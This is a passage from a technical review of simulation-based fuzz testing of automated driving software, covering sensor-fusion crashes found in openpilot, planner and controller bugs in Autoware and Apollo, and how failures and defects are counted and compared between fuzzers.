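The models don't necessarily drive like careful humans. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) ran both in simulations of 38 real cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38. A tester who relied on it would have excused software for crashes that real people had avoided. The other braked much earlier than the humans, so a tester who relied on it would blame software for crashes that many careful drivers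 couldn't have prevented. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since it includes only cut-ins where the driver avoided a crash. A proposed change to a UN guidance text, the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, would treat the competent and careful driver as a general yardstick, without presuming that any one way of applying it is better.

It is better to label crashes that a human could not avoid than to delete them, because they may still reveal a defect. Software with a delay of 0.2 seconds and the same brakes would need only 8.6 m, so it could avoid the collision at 12 m, and Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. At 18 m, the full model still hits the other car, but at 6.7 m/s, so software that hits it at the original 10 m/s has done worse than the human would have. Kim, Liu and colleagues describe a failure in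 which a vehicle cut in less than a metre ahead of Autoware, which detected it but never commanded a stop. At most speeds a human would have crashed too, but the missing command is still a fault.

Regulation 157 concerns systems that drive by themselves. With driver assistance, the model can also represent the person who is supposed to intervene. At a gap of 25 m, the full model has 4 m to spare, which is 0.4 seconds at this closing speed. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself will probably use up that time. A crash that an attentive driver could avoid while driving can therefore be unavoidable for one who is supervising.

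### Faults in the test rig

Some failures come from the simulator rather than the driving software. Kim, Liu and colleagues traced three of the defects they found to CARLA. In one, Autoware drifted off its path in a left turn and hit a building. According to the recorded commands, Autoware had steered further and further left, but CARLA had not applied the steering properly. In another, the map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as an ordinary lane. The third defect was that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results.

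Delays in the bridge, the program that passes data between the simulator and the driving software, can make the software brake late. Like Zhong and colleagues' lockstep, DriveFuzz guards against this by running the driving software on the simulator's clock.

A misplaced sensor is harder to notice because nothing looks broken. Suppose the simulator mounts the camera 1.2 m above the road while the software assumes 1.5 m. If the software judges distance from how far below the horizon a car's wheels appear, its distance estimates will all be 25% too long. It will estimate that a car 30 m away is 37.5 m away and brake too late, and the fuzzer will report a perception fault.

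Testers can screen for these problems at several points:

1. Before fuzzing, they can run the starting scenarios without other traffic. Kim, Liu and colleagues did this with all 40 of theirs to confirm that the software could complete each route. They can also place a car at a known distance and check the estimate.
2. They can cause failures deliberately to test the oracles. When Kim, Liu and colleagues forced the car to steer left in 100 scenarios, their lane oracle missed four departures because of a known fault in CARLA's lane sensor. The collision, speeding, red-light and immobility oracles missed nothing. Such crude errors say little about borderline cases, though.
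3. After a failure, they can replay the recorded messages and check each step: whether the sensor data matched the scene, whether perception interpreted them correctly, and whether the car moved as the software had commanded.

Even then, it can be unclear where the fault lies. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Apollo 7.0 and found 50 runs in which the car failed to change lanes before a turn and got stuck. Apollo treats a lane change as possible only if the distance between the centres of the two lanes is less than the sum of half of each lane's width and 0.3 m. For lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit is 3.8 m, and in the case they examined the distance was 3.88 m. They classify this partly as a configuration error in Apollo, and a patch fixed it. But the centres of two adjoining 3.5 m lanes should be 3.5 m apart, so unless there was a strip of road between the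 lanes, the map was inconsistent and the test rig was partly at fault.

### Failing scenarios and defects

A fuzzer can turn one crash into many by varying the scenario slightly, so the number of failing scenarios depends on how long it keeps doing this. In three six-hour trials on Autoware, Kim, Liu and colleagues found an average of 19 failures when the driving-quality score guided the search and 10 without guidance. The 19 came from three defects, one of which had already appeared in the starting scenario. These totals don't show that guidance uncovered any additional defects.

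To estimate the number of defects, testers have to group failures that have the same cause. Every grouping method sometimes puts failures with different causes together and sometimes separates failures with the same cause.

| Failures grouped by | One defect may count as several if | Several defects may count as one if |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario values | It appears in both rain and sunshine | They appear in nearly identical traffic |
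| The car's path or type of crash | It causes a collision on one road and a lane departure on another | They all make the car brake too late |
| Messages inside the software | It leads to different error messages | They end in the same error message |
| The effect of a repair | The repair is incomplete | The repair hides them all, for example by slowing the car |

Scenario values are the easiest to compare but the least informative about causes, since the same defect can appear in very different traffic. The car's path is more closely related to what went wrong, and Zhong and colleagues used it to count distinct failures in openpilot. Internal messages are more informative, but using them requires access to the software and knowledge of how it works. A repair gives the strongest evidence, but someone has to write it first.

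The result of a fuzzing campaign can depend on whether researchers count failures, groups of similar failures, or causes. Kim, Han and colleagues ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures. They sorted these into 156 groups by the oracle that reported them, the vehicles' movements, and Apollo's internal decisions and error messages. They then reduced the groups to 15 causes by manual analysis, with each cause accounting for between 2 and 88 failures.

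They then patched four of the 15, which together accounted for 186 failures, and report that the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. The other 11 rest on their reading of the logs. Some of these are named for a symptom, such as "destination reach failure", and may include more than one defect. A single crash can also require two defects at once, so counting crashes may understate the number of defects.

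### What this does to comparisons between fuzzers

Papers differ in what they count as a failure. Among 125 studies of fuzzing for AI systems published up to February 2026, 44 used oracles based on rules or specifications, 35 compared different models or programs, 26 looked for software crashes and error messages, and 25 looked for inconsistent behaviour, with some studies using more than one method. In most of this literature, "crash" means that a program stopped running, not a vehicle collision. The most commonly reported failures were wrong classifications, in 49 studies, followed by programs that stopped or raised errors, in 33. Only six studies reported safety violations.

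Even among driving fuzzers, the definition of failure can determine the result. Only four of the 15 causes in the SafePlanner campaign involved collisions, so at most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or didn't complete its task. An oracle that detected only collisions would have missed at least 78% of the failures in the same runs. The repeat of the MORLOT experiment showed that even a change in how a program detects collisions can remove one method's apparent advantage.

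Claims that one fuzzer beats another therefore need care. Kim, Liu and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would inevitably miss 26 of the 34 defects they found. They base this on its source code, not on running the two fuzzers side by side. One reason it would miss defects is that it can vary less of the scenario, which is a limitation of its search. Another is that it counts only collisions between vehicles as failures, but someone could add a red-light oracle without changing the search.

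A fair comparison would give both fuzzers the same software version and simulation time, save every run, and apply one set of oracles and one grouping method to all the recordings. Kim, Han and colleagues came close to this when they compared SafePlanner with simplified versions of itself. In nine hours, the full version found ten distinct causes of failure and random testing found four. They applied the same rules for what counted to both, but they don't report repeated trials, so some of the difference could be luck.

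## Sensor-fusion failures found in openpilot

FusED is a fuzzer that searches openpilot for collisions with objects that one of the car's sensors had measured correctly. Zhong and colleagues released a preprint in 2021 and published the study in 2022. They tested openpilot 0.8.5 in CARLA 0.9.11, on a simulated car with a camera and a radar. That version of openpilot used fused data only for speed control and relied on the camera alone for steering, so they looked only at collisions in the car's own lane.

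### How openpilot combined camera and radar

The camera network outputs possible leads, each with a distance, a sideways position, a relative speed and a confidence. The radar software outputs the same measurements without a confidence. To choose one lead, openpilot 0.8.5 applied these rules in order and stopped at the first one that gave an answer:

1. The low-speed rule: if the car is travelling at less than 4 m/s and a vehicle is close, use the nearest radar lead.
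2. The confidence rule: if no camera lead has a confidence above 50%, report that there is no vehicle ahead.
3. The matching rule: if a radar lead matches the camera lead, use the best-matching radar lead. If none matches, use the camera lead.

Above about 14 km/h, the radar could improve the measurements of a vehicle the camera network had found, but it couldn't add one the network had missed.

In one of the crashes that FusED found, a cyclist cuts in from the right. Just before this, the lane ahead is empty. The camera network outputs a lead at 13.7 m with 0.1% confidence, the radar outputs one at 19.2 m, and the confidence rule correctly drops both. A moment later the cyclist is 2.9 m ahead. The radar reading of 3.9 m is nearly right, but the camera estimate is 11.8 m with 13.5% confidence. Because that confidence is below 50%, the fusion output is again "no vehicle", and the car accelerates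 until it hits the cyclist.

Deleting the confidence rule would not be a good fix, because the same rule had just prevented the car from reacting to a radar lead that wasn't in its lane. Radars also pick up many harmless objects. A manhole cover can produce an echo just like a stopped car's, and a car that braked for every such echo would be unusable and would probably endanger the traffic behind it.

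### Fusion faults and fusion errors

A fusion fault occurs when the fused estimate is worse than one of the sensor readings that went into it. Zhong and colleagues define it for a single time step as

min(dist(camera, truth), dist(radar, truth)) + tolerance < dist(fused, truth)

To calculate "dist", FusED compares the three measurements with the true values from the simulator and counts how many are wrong by more than a set limit: 4 m for the distance ahead, 1 m for the sideways position and 2.5 m/s for the relative speed. The limits roughly reflect the size of a car and the steps in which a driver changes openpilot's cruising speed. When FusED scores a scenario, it counts a frame as faulty if at least one sensor is within all three limits but the fused estimate is outside at least one.

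If the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, the radar reads 21.5 m and the other measurements are correct, a fused distance of 26 m is a fault, because its 6 m error exceeds the limit while the radar's error does not. A fused distance of 23.5 m is not a fault, because its 3.5 m error is within the limit, even though the radar reading is more accurate.

The limits are the same at every distance, so they are too loose close to the car and too strict far away. For the cyclist at 2.9 m, a reading of 6.8 m would count as accurate. For a lorry 100 m ahead, an error of 5 m is a fault but hardly affects the driving. Zhong and colleagues saw faults in which openpilot misjudged the distance to a faraway vehicle and nothing happened.

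They therefore use "fusion error" only for a collision that the fusion method caused. They attribute the collision to the method as a whole because several faults can contribute to a crash, and it is hard to tell which one was decisive.

### Searching for crashes with faulty fusion

FusED uses a genetic search much like AV-Fuzzer's, but with a fitness function that also includes the faults inside openpilot. It looks for scenarios with the lowest value of

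F = −F_failure + F_d − 2 · F_fusion

F_failure is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. F_d is AV-Fuzzer's safety potential, the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. F_fusion is the share of faulty frames in the 2.5-second "pre-crash period".

If two scenarios end in equally bad crashes but only one has faults, in 40 of the last 50 frames, its F_fusion is 0.8 and its total is 1.6 lower than the other's. The search therefore ranks it higher as a parent. Without the last term, the two would tie, and the fuzzer could use many runs on variations of a crash in which both sensors had failed.

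Each scenario consists of 76 values. Two set the sun's position and eight set the weather. Each of six other vehicles has eleven values, one for its type and two for each of five moments during the run, when it gets a new speed and may change lanes. These vehicles can drive at up to 1.5 times the speed limit. Zhong and colleagues used two roads, a straight local road, where openpilot's top speed was 35 mph, and a motorway that curves left, where it was 45 mph. Cyclists and motorcycles appeared only on the local road.

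Zhong and colleagues also tested two fusion methods, openpilot's own rules and MathWorks' *forward collision warning using sensor fusion*, an example program that uses a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate for each object, predicts where the object should be at the next step, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. If it predicts 20 m, the radar reading is 24 m and the measurement has a weight of 0.25, the new estimate is 21 m. The MathWorks program combines camera and radar leads into tracked objects and outputs the nearest ones in the car's lane, so it can output a vehicle that the camera hasn't confidently detected. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the program in Python with a simpler filter to fit openpilot's data, and they warn that this may have introduced errors that the original doesn't have.

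The researchers also had to build their own simulated radar, because openpilot's official connection to CARLA had none. They gave it the range and field of view of a real Delphi model and used a standard clustering program to group its raw points into objects. The results depend on how realistic this radar is, because a simulated radar with less noise than a real one makes any rule that ignores radar data look worse than it is.

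### Replaying a crash with ideal fusion

A crash with many fusion faults might still have happened with perfect fusion, for instance because the other car cut in too late for anyone to stop. To check this, FusED reruns the scenario and, at the start of the pre-crash period, replaces the fusion method with one that always outputs the sensor reading closest to the truth. If the collision no longer happens, FusED counts the original crash as a fusion error. Otherwise, it discards the crash.

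The ideal method exists only in simulation, because a real car doesn't have the true values. Even there, it can only choose between readings the sensors produced. In the cyclist's case, it would output the radar's 3.9 m rather than the true 2.9 m.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes between the two runs, so Zhong and colleagues ran CARLA and openpilot in lockstep. By default, neither program waits for the other, and the simulated time between two updates depends on how long the computer takes to calculate them. A crash could then disappear in the second run just because the processor was less busy, and FusED would wrongly classify the crash as a fusion failure.

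To limit random variation between runs, the researchers fixed CARLA's time step at 0.01 seconds, fixed the random seed for the traffic, and changed openpilot so that it ran on the simulator's clock and its modules waited for one another. They also gave openpilot four simulated seconds to start all its modules before each scenario. They then repeated 100 runs with a collision and 100 without one, using the original fusion, and all 200 had the same outcome. If even 3% of all collisions failed to repeat, there would be only about a one in 20 chance that all 100 in the sample would repeat, so random variation can explain few of the fusion errors.

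The modified openpilot differs from the software that runs in cars, where messages do arrive late. Zhong and colleagues argue that openpilot should drive better with fresh data than with old data, so the errors they found should remain in the unmodified software. That is plausible for most of the errors, but the modification rules out one kind of fusion failure. If a delay makes the software combine a new radar reading with an old camera image, the two can disagree even though both were correct when the sensors took them. This cannot happen when every module waits.

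### What the replay can get wrong

The check misses some crashes that better fusion would have prevented, because its ideal method must pick either the camera or the radar reading rather than combine them. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 25 m away, the camera estimates 30 m and the radar reads 20 m. Averaging the two would give the correct distance, but if the ideal method picks 30 m, the car may still brake too late.

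FusED also misses crashes in which the decisive fault came early. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s is 50 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it must immediately brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a collision. If openpilot doesn't brake that hard, the replay also ends in a collision, and FusED discards the crash even if the fusion rules had dropped the vehicle two seconds earlier. The count therefore depends on the length of the pre-crash period. In one comparison, FusED found an average of 48.6 distinct fusion errors with a period of 1.5 seconds and 58.3 with 3.5 seconds.

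Because the check counts only collisions, it doesn't measure the opposite mistake, in which the fusion method accepts a false reading and the car brakes unnecessarily.

Zhong and colleagues claim that the check produces no false positives. This is right if a fusion error is any crash that disappears with ideal fusion. But they also say that the failure should be one that a usable fusion method without extra knowledge could have avoided, and the ideal method has extra knowledge because it knows which sensor is right. When it prevents a crash, this shows that a good enough reading was available, but not that any practical rule could have recognised the reading as good. A rule for the cyclist would have had to ignore the radar's reading of 19.2 m and then accept its reading of 3.9 m moments later. That seems possible, since a close object is a more urgent reason to brake, but someone would have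 to write and test the rule.

Zhong and colleagues' term "root cause" is also too strong. The cyclist crash probably would not have happened if the camera network had been more than 50% confident and had estimated the distance well. The network and the fusion rules were both causes, in the sense that changing either could have prevented the crash.

### Counting distinct errors

To tell fusion errors apart, FusED divides the lane into 30 stretches of about 5 m and the range of speeds into 10 bands of about 4 m/s, then records the band of the car's average speed on each stretch. It counts two errors as distinct if their recorded bands differ on at least one stretch.

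For example, the fuzzer produced two versions of the cyclist crash that differed only in what a yellow car did in the left lane. The car running openpilot drove the same way in both, so they count as one. A crash into a motorcycle at high speed near the end of the road counts separately.

A difference on one stretch isn't much, though. If a speed band ends at 12 m/s, two crashes with average speeds of 11.9 and 12.1 m/s on one stretch count as distinct, even if the confidence rule caused both.

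### How much the search helped

Zhong and colleagues compared FusED with random search and with the same genetic search without F_fusion. Each campaign had ten generations of 50 simulations, and each simulation lasted up to 20 simulated seconds. They ran three campaigns per search method for each combination of two roads and two fusion methods, for a total of 18,000 simulations.

On average, FusED found 25% to 58% more distinct fusion errors than the better of the two baselines, depending on the road and the fusion method. When errors were not grouped by trajectory, the gain was 23% to 65%.

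Zhong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for all four combinations of road and fusion method. That is the lowest value an exact one-sided rank test can give when comparing three runs with three others, and it occurs only if every run on one side ranks above every run on the other. So FusED probably does find more of these errors than the baselines do, but three runs are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

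The gain is also modest for a search with access to openpilot's internal data. One likely reason is that fusion errors were common in the chosen scenarios. Around 50 distinct errors in 500 simulations is one in ten, and at that rate an unguided search finds many of them. Another likely reason is that the fusion term, F_fusion, doesn't always separate fusion errors from other crashes. In one of the four combinations, it only just distinguished them at the usual significance level.

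The comparison with the search that lacked F_fusion is more useful to fuzzer developers because it isolates the benefit of looking inside the system. With a pre-crash period of 1.5 seconds, that search found an average of 32.7 distinct errors, while FusED found 48.6.

### Three more crashes, and what a camera test would have shown

Zhong and colleagues traced three other crashes step by step. In the first, a green car ahead of openpilot tries to change lanes, hits a red car and blocks the road. The radar still measures the green car accurately, but the camera network's confidence is 49.9%, so the confidence rule removes the green car and openpilot drives into it.

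In the second case, the camera network overestimates the distance to a green car ahead. One radar lead is close to the truth, but another, from a Tesla Cybertruck in the left lane, fits the wrong camera estimate better, so the matching rule picks the Cybertruck. openpilot slows down too gently and hits the green car.

The third failure involves the Kalman filter method. A police car cuts in from the right, and the radar measures it well. But the method considers only vehicles already in openpilot's lane, so it uses the camera's lead data, which overestimates the distance. By the time it switches to the radar lead, openpilot can no longer stop.

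| Crash | Camera network | Radar | Fusion output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist cuts in | 8.9 m too far, confidence 13.5% | 1 m too far | No vehicle |
| Green car blocks the road | Confidence 49.9% | Accurate | No vehicle |
| Green car ahead, Cybertruck alongside | Distance too long | One accurate lead among several | The Cybertruck |
| Police car cuts in | Distance too long | Accurate | The camera's estimate |

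The camera network made an error in all four crashes, so testing the network alone could have revealed part of the problem. If the test images had included a cyclist 2.9 m ahead, the test would have recorded a distance error of 8.9 m and, at a 50% threshold, a missed detection. It would also have recorded the overestimated distances. The green car that blocked the road is a borderline case, because 49.9% counts as a miss at a 50% threshold but as a correct detection at 49%. A score averaged over many thresholds would hardly reflect the difference.

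But the test would not have shown that the radar reading was correct, that openpilot discarded it, or which of the network's mistakes lead to a crash. If openpilot had been moving at 3 m/s, the same low confidence for the cyclist would have done no harm, because the low-speed rule would have used the radar. In the Cybertruck crash, the effect of the camera's error depended on a vehicle in another lane. If that lane had been empty, the matching rule might have picked the green car's radar lead or fallen back on the camera's estimate. Testing the network on a labelled image of the green car would give the same distance error in either case.

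An engineer could also find the confidence rule's weakness without simulation, by reading the code or by running the fusion function on a camera lead with 13.5% confidence and a radar lead at 3.9 m. A recorded drive in which a real cyclist cut in would show it too. FusED adds evidence that ordinary objects on an ordinary road can produce such a combination of readings, and that planning and braking then fail to compensate. The Cybertruck crash would be much harder to predict from the code because it requires a particular camera error while another vehicle is in a particular position.

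openpilot's forward collision warning was on in every run, and it did not trigger in any of the fusion errors. In versions of that period, the warning used the radar but needed the camera network to confirm that there was a vehicle, so a camera miss could plausibly silence it as well. The driver would have had to notice the danger unaided. Zhong and colleagues chose 2.5 seconds for the pre-crash period partly because 95% of drivers react within that time. A slow driver who began to react when the fusion started to fail would reach the brake at about the moment of impact.

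### The repair

Giving the radar priority over the camera would prevent the cyclist crash, but openpilot would then stay behind a slow car in the next lane whenever that car was the nearest lead the radar detected.

Zhong and colleagues instead extended the Kalman-filter method, which already treats the radar as more than a supplement to the camera. Their version stores each radar object's sideways position and considers an object a candidate for the lead vehicle if it has moved closer to openpilot's path since the last step, even before it enters the lane. They replayed the fusion errors with this method replacing the original during the pre-crash period.

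| Road | Original fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local road | openpilot's rules | 52 | 43 (83%) |
| Local road | Kalman filter | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| Motorway | openpilot's rules | 78 | 67 (86%) |
| Motorway | Kalman filter | 26 | 13 (50%) |

In total, the repair avoided 137 of 182 errors. These figures probably overstate its benefit, because Zhong and colleagues tried it only in scenarios where the original method had already crashed. A method that is no better overall, but fails in different scenarios, would avoid many of those crashes too. The repair was also active only for the last 2.5 seconds, so the test couldn't show whether it makes openpilot brake for every car that drifts towards the lane line and back.

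A new fuzzing campaign against the repaired method would answer this, but Zhong and colleagues left that for later. They did run full campaigns against the unmodified Kalman filter and found 26 distinct errors on each road, compared with 52 and 78 for openpilot's rules. This is better evidence that the choice of fusion method matters, because the fuzzer had the same budget to look for each method's own weaknesses. Nobody can tell how much of the 83% and 86% comes from tracking sideways movement without knowing how many of the errors with openpilot's rules the unmodified Kalman filter avoids.

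Zhong and colleagues tested their approach only on openpilot. They expected it to work on Apollo and Autoware, which also merge lists of objects from separate sensors.

### How openpilot has changed since

comma.ai soon improved the camera network's lead estimates. According to the release notes reproduced in *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.10*, a correction to the training made them "significantly more accurate". The network proposes several positions for the vehicle ahead and then selects one, and the selection had been going wrong when the lead changed suddenly, as it does when someone cuts in. If version 0.8.5 had the same bug, the correction could have prevented some of FusED's crashes without any change to the fusion rules. In the same release, comma.ai replaced the radar-based collision warning with a network that predicts whether a human driver would be about to brake hard.

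A larger change began with *openpilot 0.9.0*, which introduced Experimental mode. In this mode the car drives at the speed a network predicts a human driver would choose, slowing for bends, red lights and stop signs. The driver's set speed becomes an upper limit. The old policy for following a lead vehicle remained active, so a dropped lead could still matter, although the network could now slow the car for other reasons.

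Since *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, a network has planned the car's speed in Experimental mode without the hand-written planner that used to turn its predictions into a feasible path. The standard setting, Chill mode, kept what comma.ai calls a "classical lead policy". The company improved the detection of stopped cars for that policy. It had ignored 78% of low-speed frames when training the network on lead cars, and it reduced this to 52%.

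comma.ai checked the improvement in 25 CARLA scenarios in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at various speeds. The result it published is the network's lead probability, the kind of number that the confidence rule compared with 50%. This is a sensible thing to measure, but it is a measurement of the camera network. A probability that rises from 40% to 60% could decide whether openpilot brakes under the old rules, whereas a rise from 60% to 80% might change nothing.

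In *openpilot 0.11*, the lead is only a fallback for the end-to-end policy, and users of the nightly test version had by then come to prefer Experimental mode to the older cruise control. Chill mode still combined camera and radar leads, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outsider's study of the code. The order of the rules may not have changed much either. *Radar Tracks*, a help page for sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, describes a system that first finds the vehicle with the camera and then matches it to a radar point, so it has no lead if the camera misses the vehicle. This description comes from a user's post in an online chat, so it is weak evidence of what the current code does.

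The confidence rule is therefore most likely to still matter in Chill mode, on cars whose radar openpilot can read, though a better camera network should trigger it less often. In Experimental mode the failure would be different, because an end-to-end policy that works from images has no correct radar reading to discard. If that policy misses a cyclist, openpilot could use the radar only through the lead fallback.

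Rerunning the old crashes on a current version of openpilot would show how many still happen. Zhong and colleagues published their code and examples, but openpilot's public simulator connection now uses MetaDrive instead of CARLA. Someone would have to add a radar and make the new modules run in step again.

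## Failures in planning, control and between functions

The camera network had made a mistake in each of the four openpilot crashes that Zhong and colleagues traced. But a car can also crash when every network's output is correct, because in a modular system, much of the software that plans the path and controls acceleration and braking is hand-written code with its own bugs.

### Conflicts between assistance functions

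Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking both command the brakes, so some code has to combine their commands. A feature-interaction failure occurs when each function works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary car 40 m ahead. Emergency braking commands a deceleration of 6 m/s², which would stop the car in 33 m. The cruise control is designed to ignore stationary objects, so it commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² to return to its set speed. If the car follows the latest command and the two functions' commands alternate, the average deceleration is only 2.25 m/s². The car would then need 89 m to stop, so it hits the stationary car at almost 15 m/s.

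Giving priority to the strongest braking command is the obvious fix, but it doesn't resolve every conflict. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and braking uses 7, only √(8² − 7²), or about 3.9 m/s², is left for steering. A function that tries to steer around the obstacle at 5 m/s² would then fail, although the tyres could have provided enough grip for either manoeuvre alone.

No test of a single network could show these failures. An engineer could find the first one by feeding both commands into the code that combines them, but would first have to think of testing that pair. Four functions make six pairs and eight make 28, and some pairs conflict only in particular traffic.

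In a 2018 conference paper cited in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), Ben Abdessalem and colleagues applied many-objective search to feature interactions. This search suits the problem because it can score each possible conflict between features separately. Their later work, cited in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), concerns repairing such failures automatically. In general, an automated repair tool alters the code, reruns the tests and keeps changes that help, so the quality of a repair depends on the tests. If the tests check only for collisions, a rule that always gives braking priority could pass them all and still brake for every false alarm.

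Similar conflicts can arise between automated cars. Most fuzzers test one automated car in scripted traffic, but in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) generate scenarios in which several automated cars affect one another. For instance, two cars could wait forever for each other to go, even though either would have driven on if the other had been scripted.

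### Thirty bugs in two driving systems

Kim, Liu and colleagues designed DriveFuzz to find faults anywhere between the sensors and the steering. They ran it on Autoware and on Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. DriveFuzz starts with a route and, in each cycle, adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible puddle that makes the road slippery. It then tries several variations of the addition or the weather. If none of them causes a violation, it keeps the one with the worst driving-quality score and adds something else. The scene gets harder until the car fails or the fuzzer reaches its limit and moves on to another route.

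DriveFuzz's score falls with hard acceleration and skidding as well as near misses, so it can guide the search even when there is no other vehicle to hit. In one case, DriveFuzz kept moving puddles to where Behavior Agent drove worst. The wheels spun in the water and the car didn't gain speed, so the controller kept increasing the torque. When the tyres gripped again, the car accelerated suddenly and went out of control. AV-Fuzzer looks for small distances between vehicles, so it would have had nothing to guide its search here. A test of the neural network alone would also have missed the fault, which was in the speed controller.

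It is less clear that this would happen in a real car with driver assistance. Kim, Liu and colleagues classify the bug as missing stability control, a common feature that brakes individual wheels and limits engine power in a skid. Production cars normally have this feature, regardless of the driving software they use.

| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
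| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Actuation (control) | 2 | 2 |

The table leaves out the three CARLA defects and one Autoware problem that was already known. Kim, Liu and colleagues attribute 22 of the 30 bugs to faulty program logic, six to missing features, two to bad settings and none to a network's wrong prediction. Even some of the perception bugs were in the code around the network. For example, Autoware detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs but didn't react because it failed to find the matching tags for them, which a test that only counted detections would have missed.

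These proportions also depend on the fuzzer. DriveFuzz focuses much more on other road users than on how things look, so one would expect it to find more planning bugs than vision bugs. Some of the bugs also need unlikely conditions. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's lidar detected the flat road ahead, the perception system mistook it for an obstacle, and the car stopped permanently. This requires a slope of more than 30 degrees (a 58% gradient), far steeper than ordinary public roads.

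### Two bugs that cross layers

One of Autoware's collisions happened because neither perception nor the planner accounted for the car's size. Perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, which would have been fine if the planner had then allowed for the car's size. If the centre of a car 1.8 m wide passes 0.7 m from an obstacle on a turn, the path looks clear, but the side of the car overlaps the obstacle by 20 cm.

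The crash happened only when the obstacle stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from Autoware's starting position. If a fuzzer placed obstacles at random along a 30 m stretch, about one in 45 would fall in this 66 cm window. Autoware had perceived the obstacle correctly, so a test of the detection network would have passed. Separate tests of the perception and planning code could also have passed if each team had assumed that the other's code added the width of the car.

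The second bug began in Autoware's controller, which steers towards a point some distance ahead on the planned path. The default minimum for that distance was too large. With a look-ahead of 6 m, for example, a car starts turning about 6 m before a sharp corner. In a tight right turn at low speed, Autoware therefore drove over the kerb. Its perception then failed to identify the objects in this unexpected path, and the car hit things like fences and street lights.

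A network test might have revealed the second half of this failure, but only with images taken from a car mounting the kerb. A tester would be unlikely to collect such images without knowing about the control fault, since a well-driven car doesn't produce them.

### Reading the planner's code

Kim, Han and colleagues concentrated on planning and used Apollo 7.0's source code to decide what SafePlanner should test. At every step, Apollo sorts the situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as lane following, a stop sign or an emergency stop. Each scene has stages, which for a right turn at traffic lights are stopping, creeping forward and driving through. Each stage runs a series of tasks that calculate the path.

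The code allows only certain changes from one scene to another. Kim, Han and colleagues worked through it and found 80 possible transitions, including those in which the scene stays the same. They could test 30. The rest needed map details the simulator didn't provide, or changes to Apollo's settings.

Each scenario also included one other vehicle, which could start in any of eight positions around the ego vehicle and combine one of three changes of speed with one of three sideways movements. Of these 72 possibilities, 32 remained after removing those unlikely to interfere with the ego vehicle. Combining the transitions with these behaviours gave 712 starting scenarios, and the fuzzer varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed to produce 20,635 tests in total.

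SafePlanner's tests are designed to reach rarely used parts of the planner, whereas a fuzzer that knows nothing about the code might spend most of its time on lane following. Code coverage is also informative here because a hand-written planner, unlike a neural network, makes its decisions through branches in the code, which tests can miss. SafePlanner ran 84% of the planner's functions and took 63% of its decision branches, excluding code that could not be reached in this set-up.

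One gap in coverage was that Apollo never ran the creep stage of the right turn, because with its configured settings the car always exceeded the speed at which the planner skips that stage. Kim, Liu and colleagues had rejected code coverage as a guide for DriveFuzz because it soon stops rising, but it can still show afterwards what the search didn't reach.

### A deadlock and a late stop

In 48 of SafePlanner's 520 failures, Apollo stopped at a stop sign during a change of route and never drove on. Kim, Han and colleagues traced one case as follows:

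1. Apollo needs to change lanes and then turn right at a junction with a stop sign. The lane change fails.
2. Apollo calculates a new route, which clears the planner's history, so the planner has to work out the current scene again.
3. The front of the car is already past the stop line. The planner therefore selects lane following instead of the stop-sign scene.
4. Apollo makes the car stop by placing a virtual wall in front of it. Only the stop-sign scene can remove this wall, so the car stays where it is.

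This is a feature interaction within a single planner. It is reasonable to clear the history after a change of route, and to have the stop-sign scene remove the wall. The car gets stuck only when the new route arrives shortly after the front of the car has crossed the line. No neural network produced a wrong output, so testing one alone would not have revealed the fault. A driver-assistance system that doesn't handle stop signs can't have this fault, but a similar one can occur in any system that resets one function while another is waiting for it.

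A rarer failure, found in only two cases, is closer to driver assistance. Apollo approached a stopped vehicle, didn't detect it reliably until it was about 20 m away, and hit it. Kim, Han and colleagues calculate that Apollo could have stopped in about 6.5 m at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². They attribute the failure to the path optimisation, which favoured comfort and didn't let the car brake that hard.

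The reported figures suggest that a limit on hard braking alone doesn't explain the failure. A braking distance of 6.5 m at 6 m/s² corresponds to a speed of 8.8 m/s, and from that speed a car can stop within 20 m by braking at only 2 m/s². Apollo didn't need to sacrifice much comfort as long as it started braking at once, so it must have braked late or very weakly.

A test of the perception network could have shown that detection was unreliable beyond 20 m. But that result would have led engineers to focus on the network, even though the planner received detections early enough to stop the car.

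### Faults that Apollo absorbed

In the failures so far, the sensors themselves worked. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, damaged the data from Apollo's camera and lidar and watched what the car did. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. For each fault, it

1. runs a scenario without the fault, and continues only if Apollo drives safely;
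2. repeats the scenario with the fault at several random settings, such as different angles and lengths of raindrop streaks on the lens;
3. uses a genetic search to find worse settings, favouring those that bring the car closer to a collision or take it further from its original path;
4. blames the fault for violations in that scenario only if more than five settings cause one.

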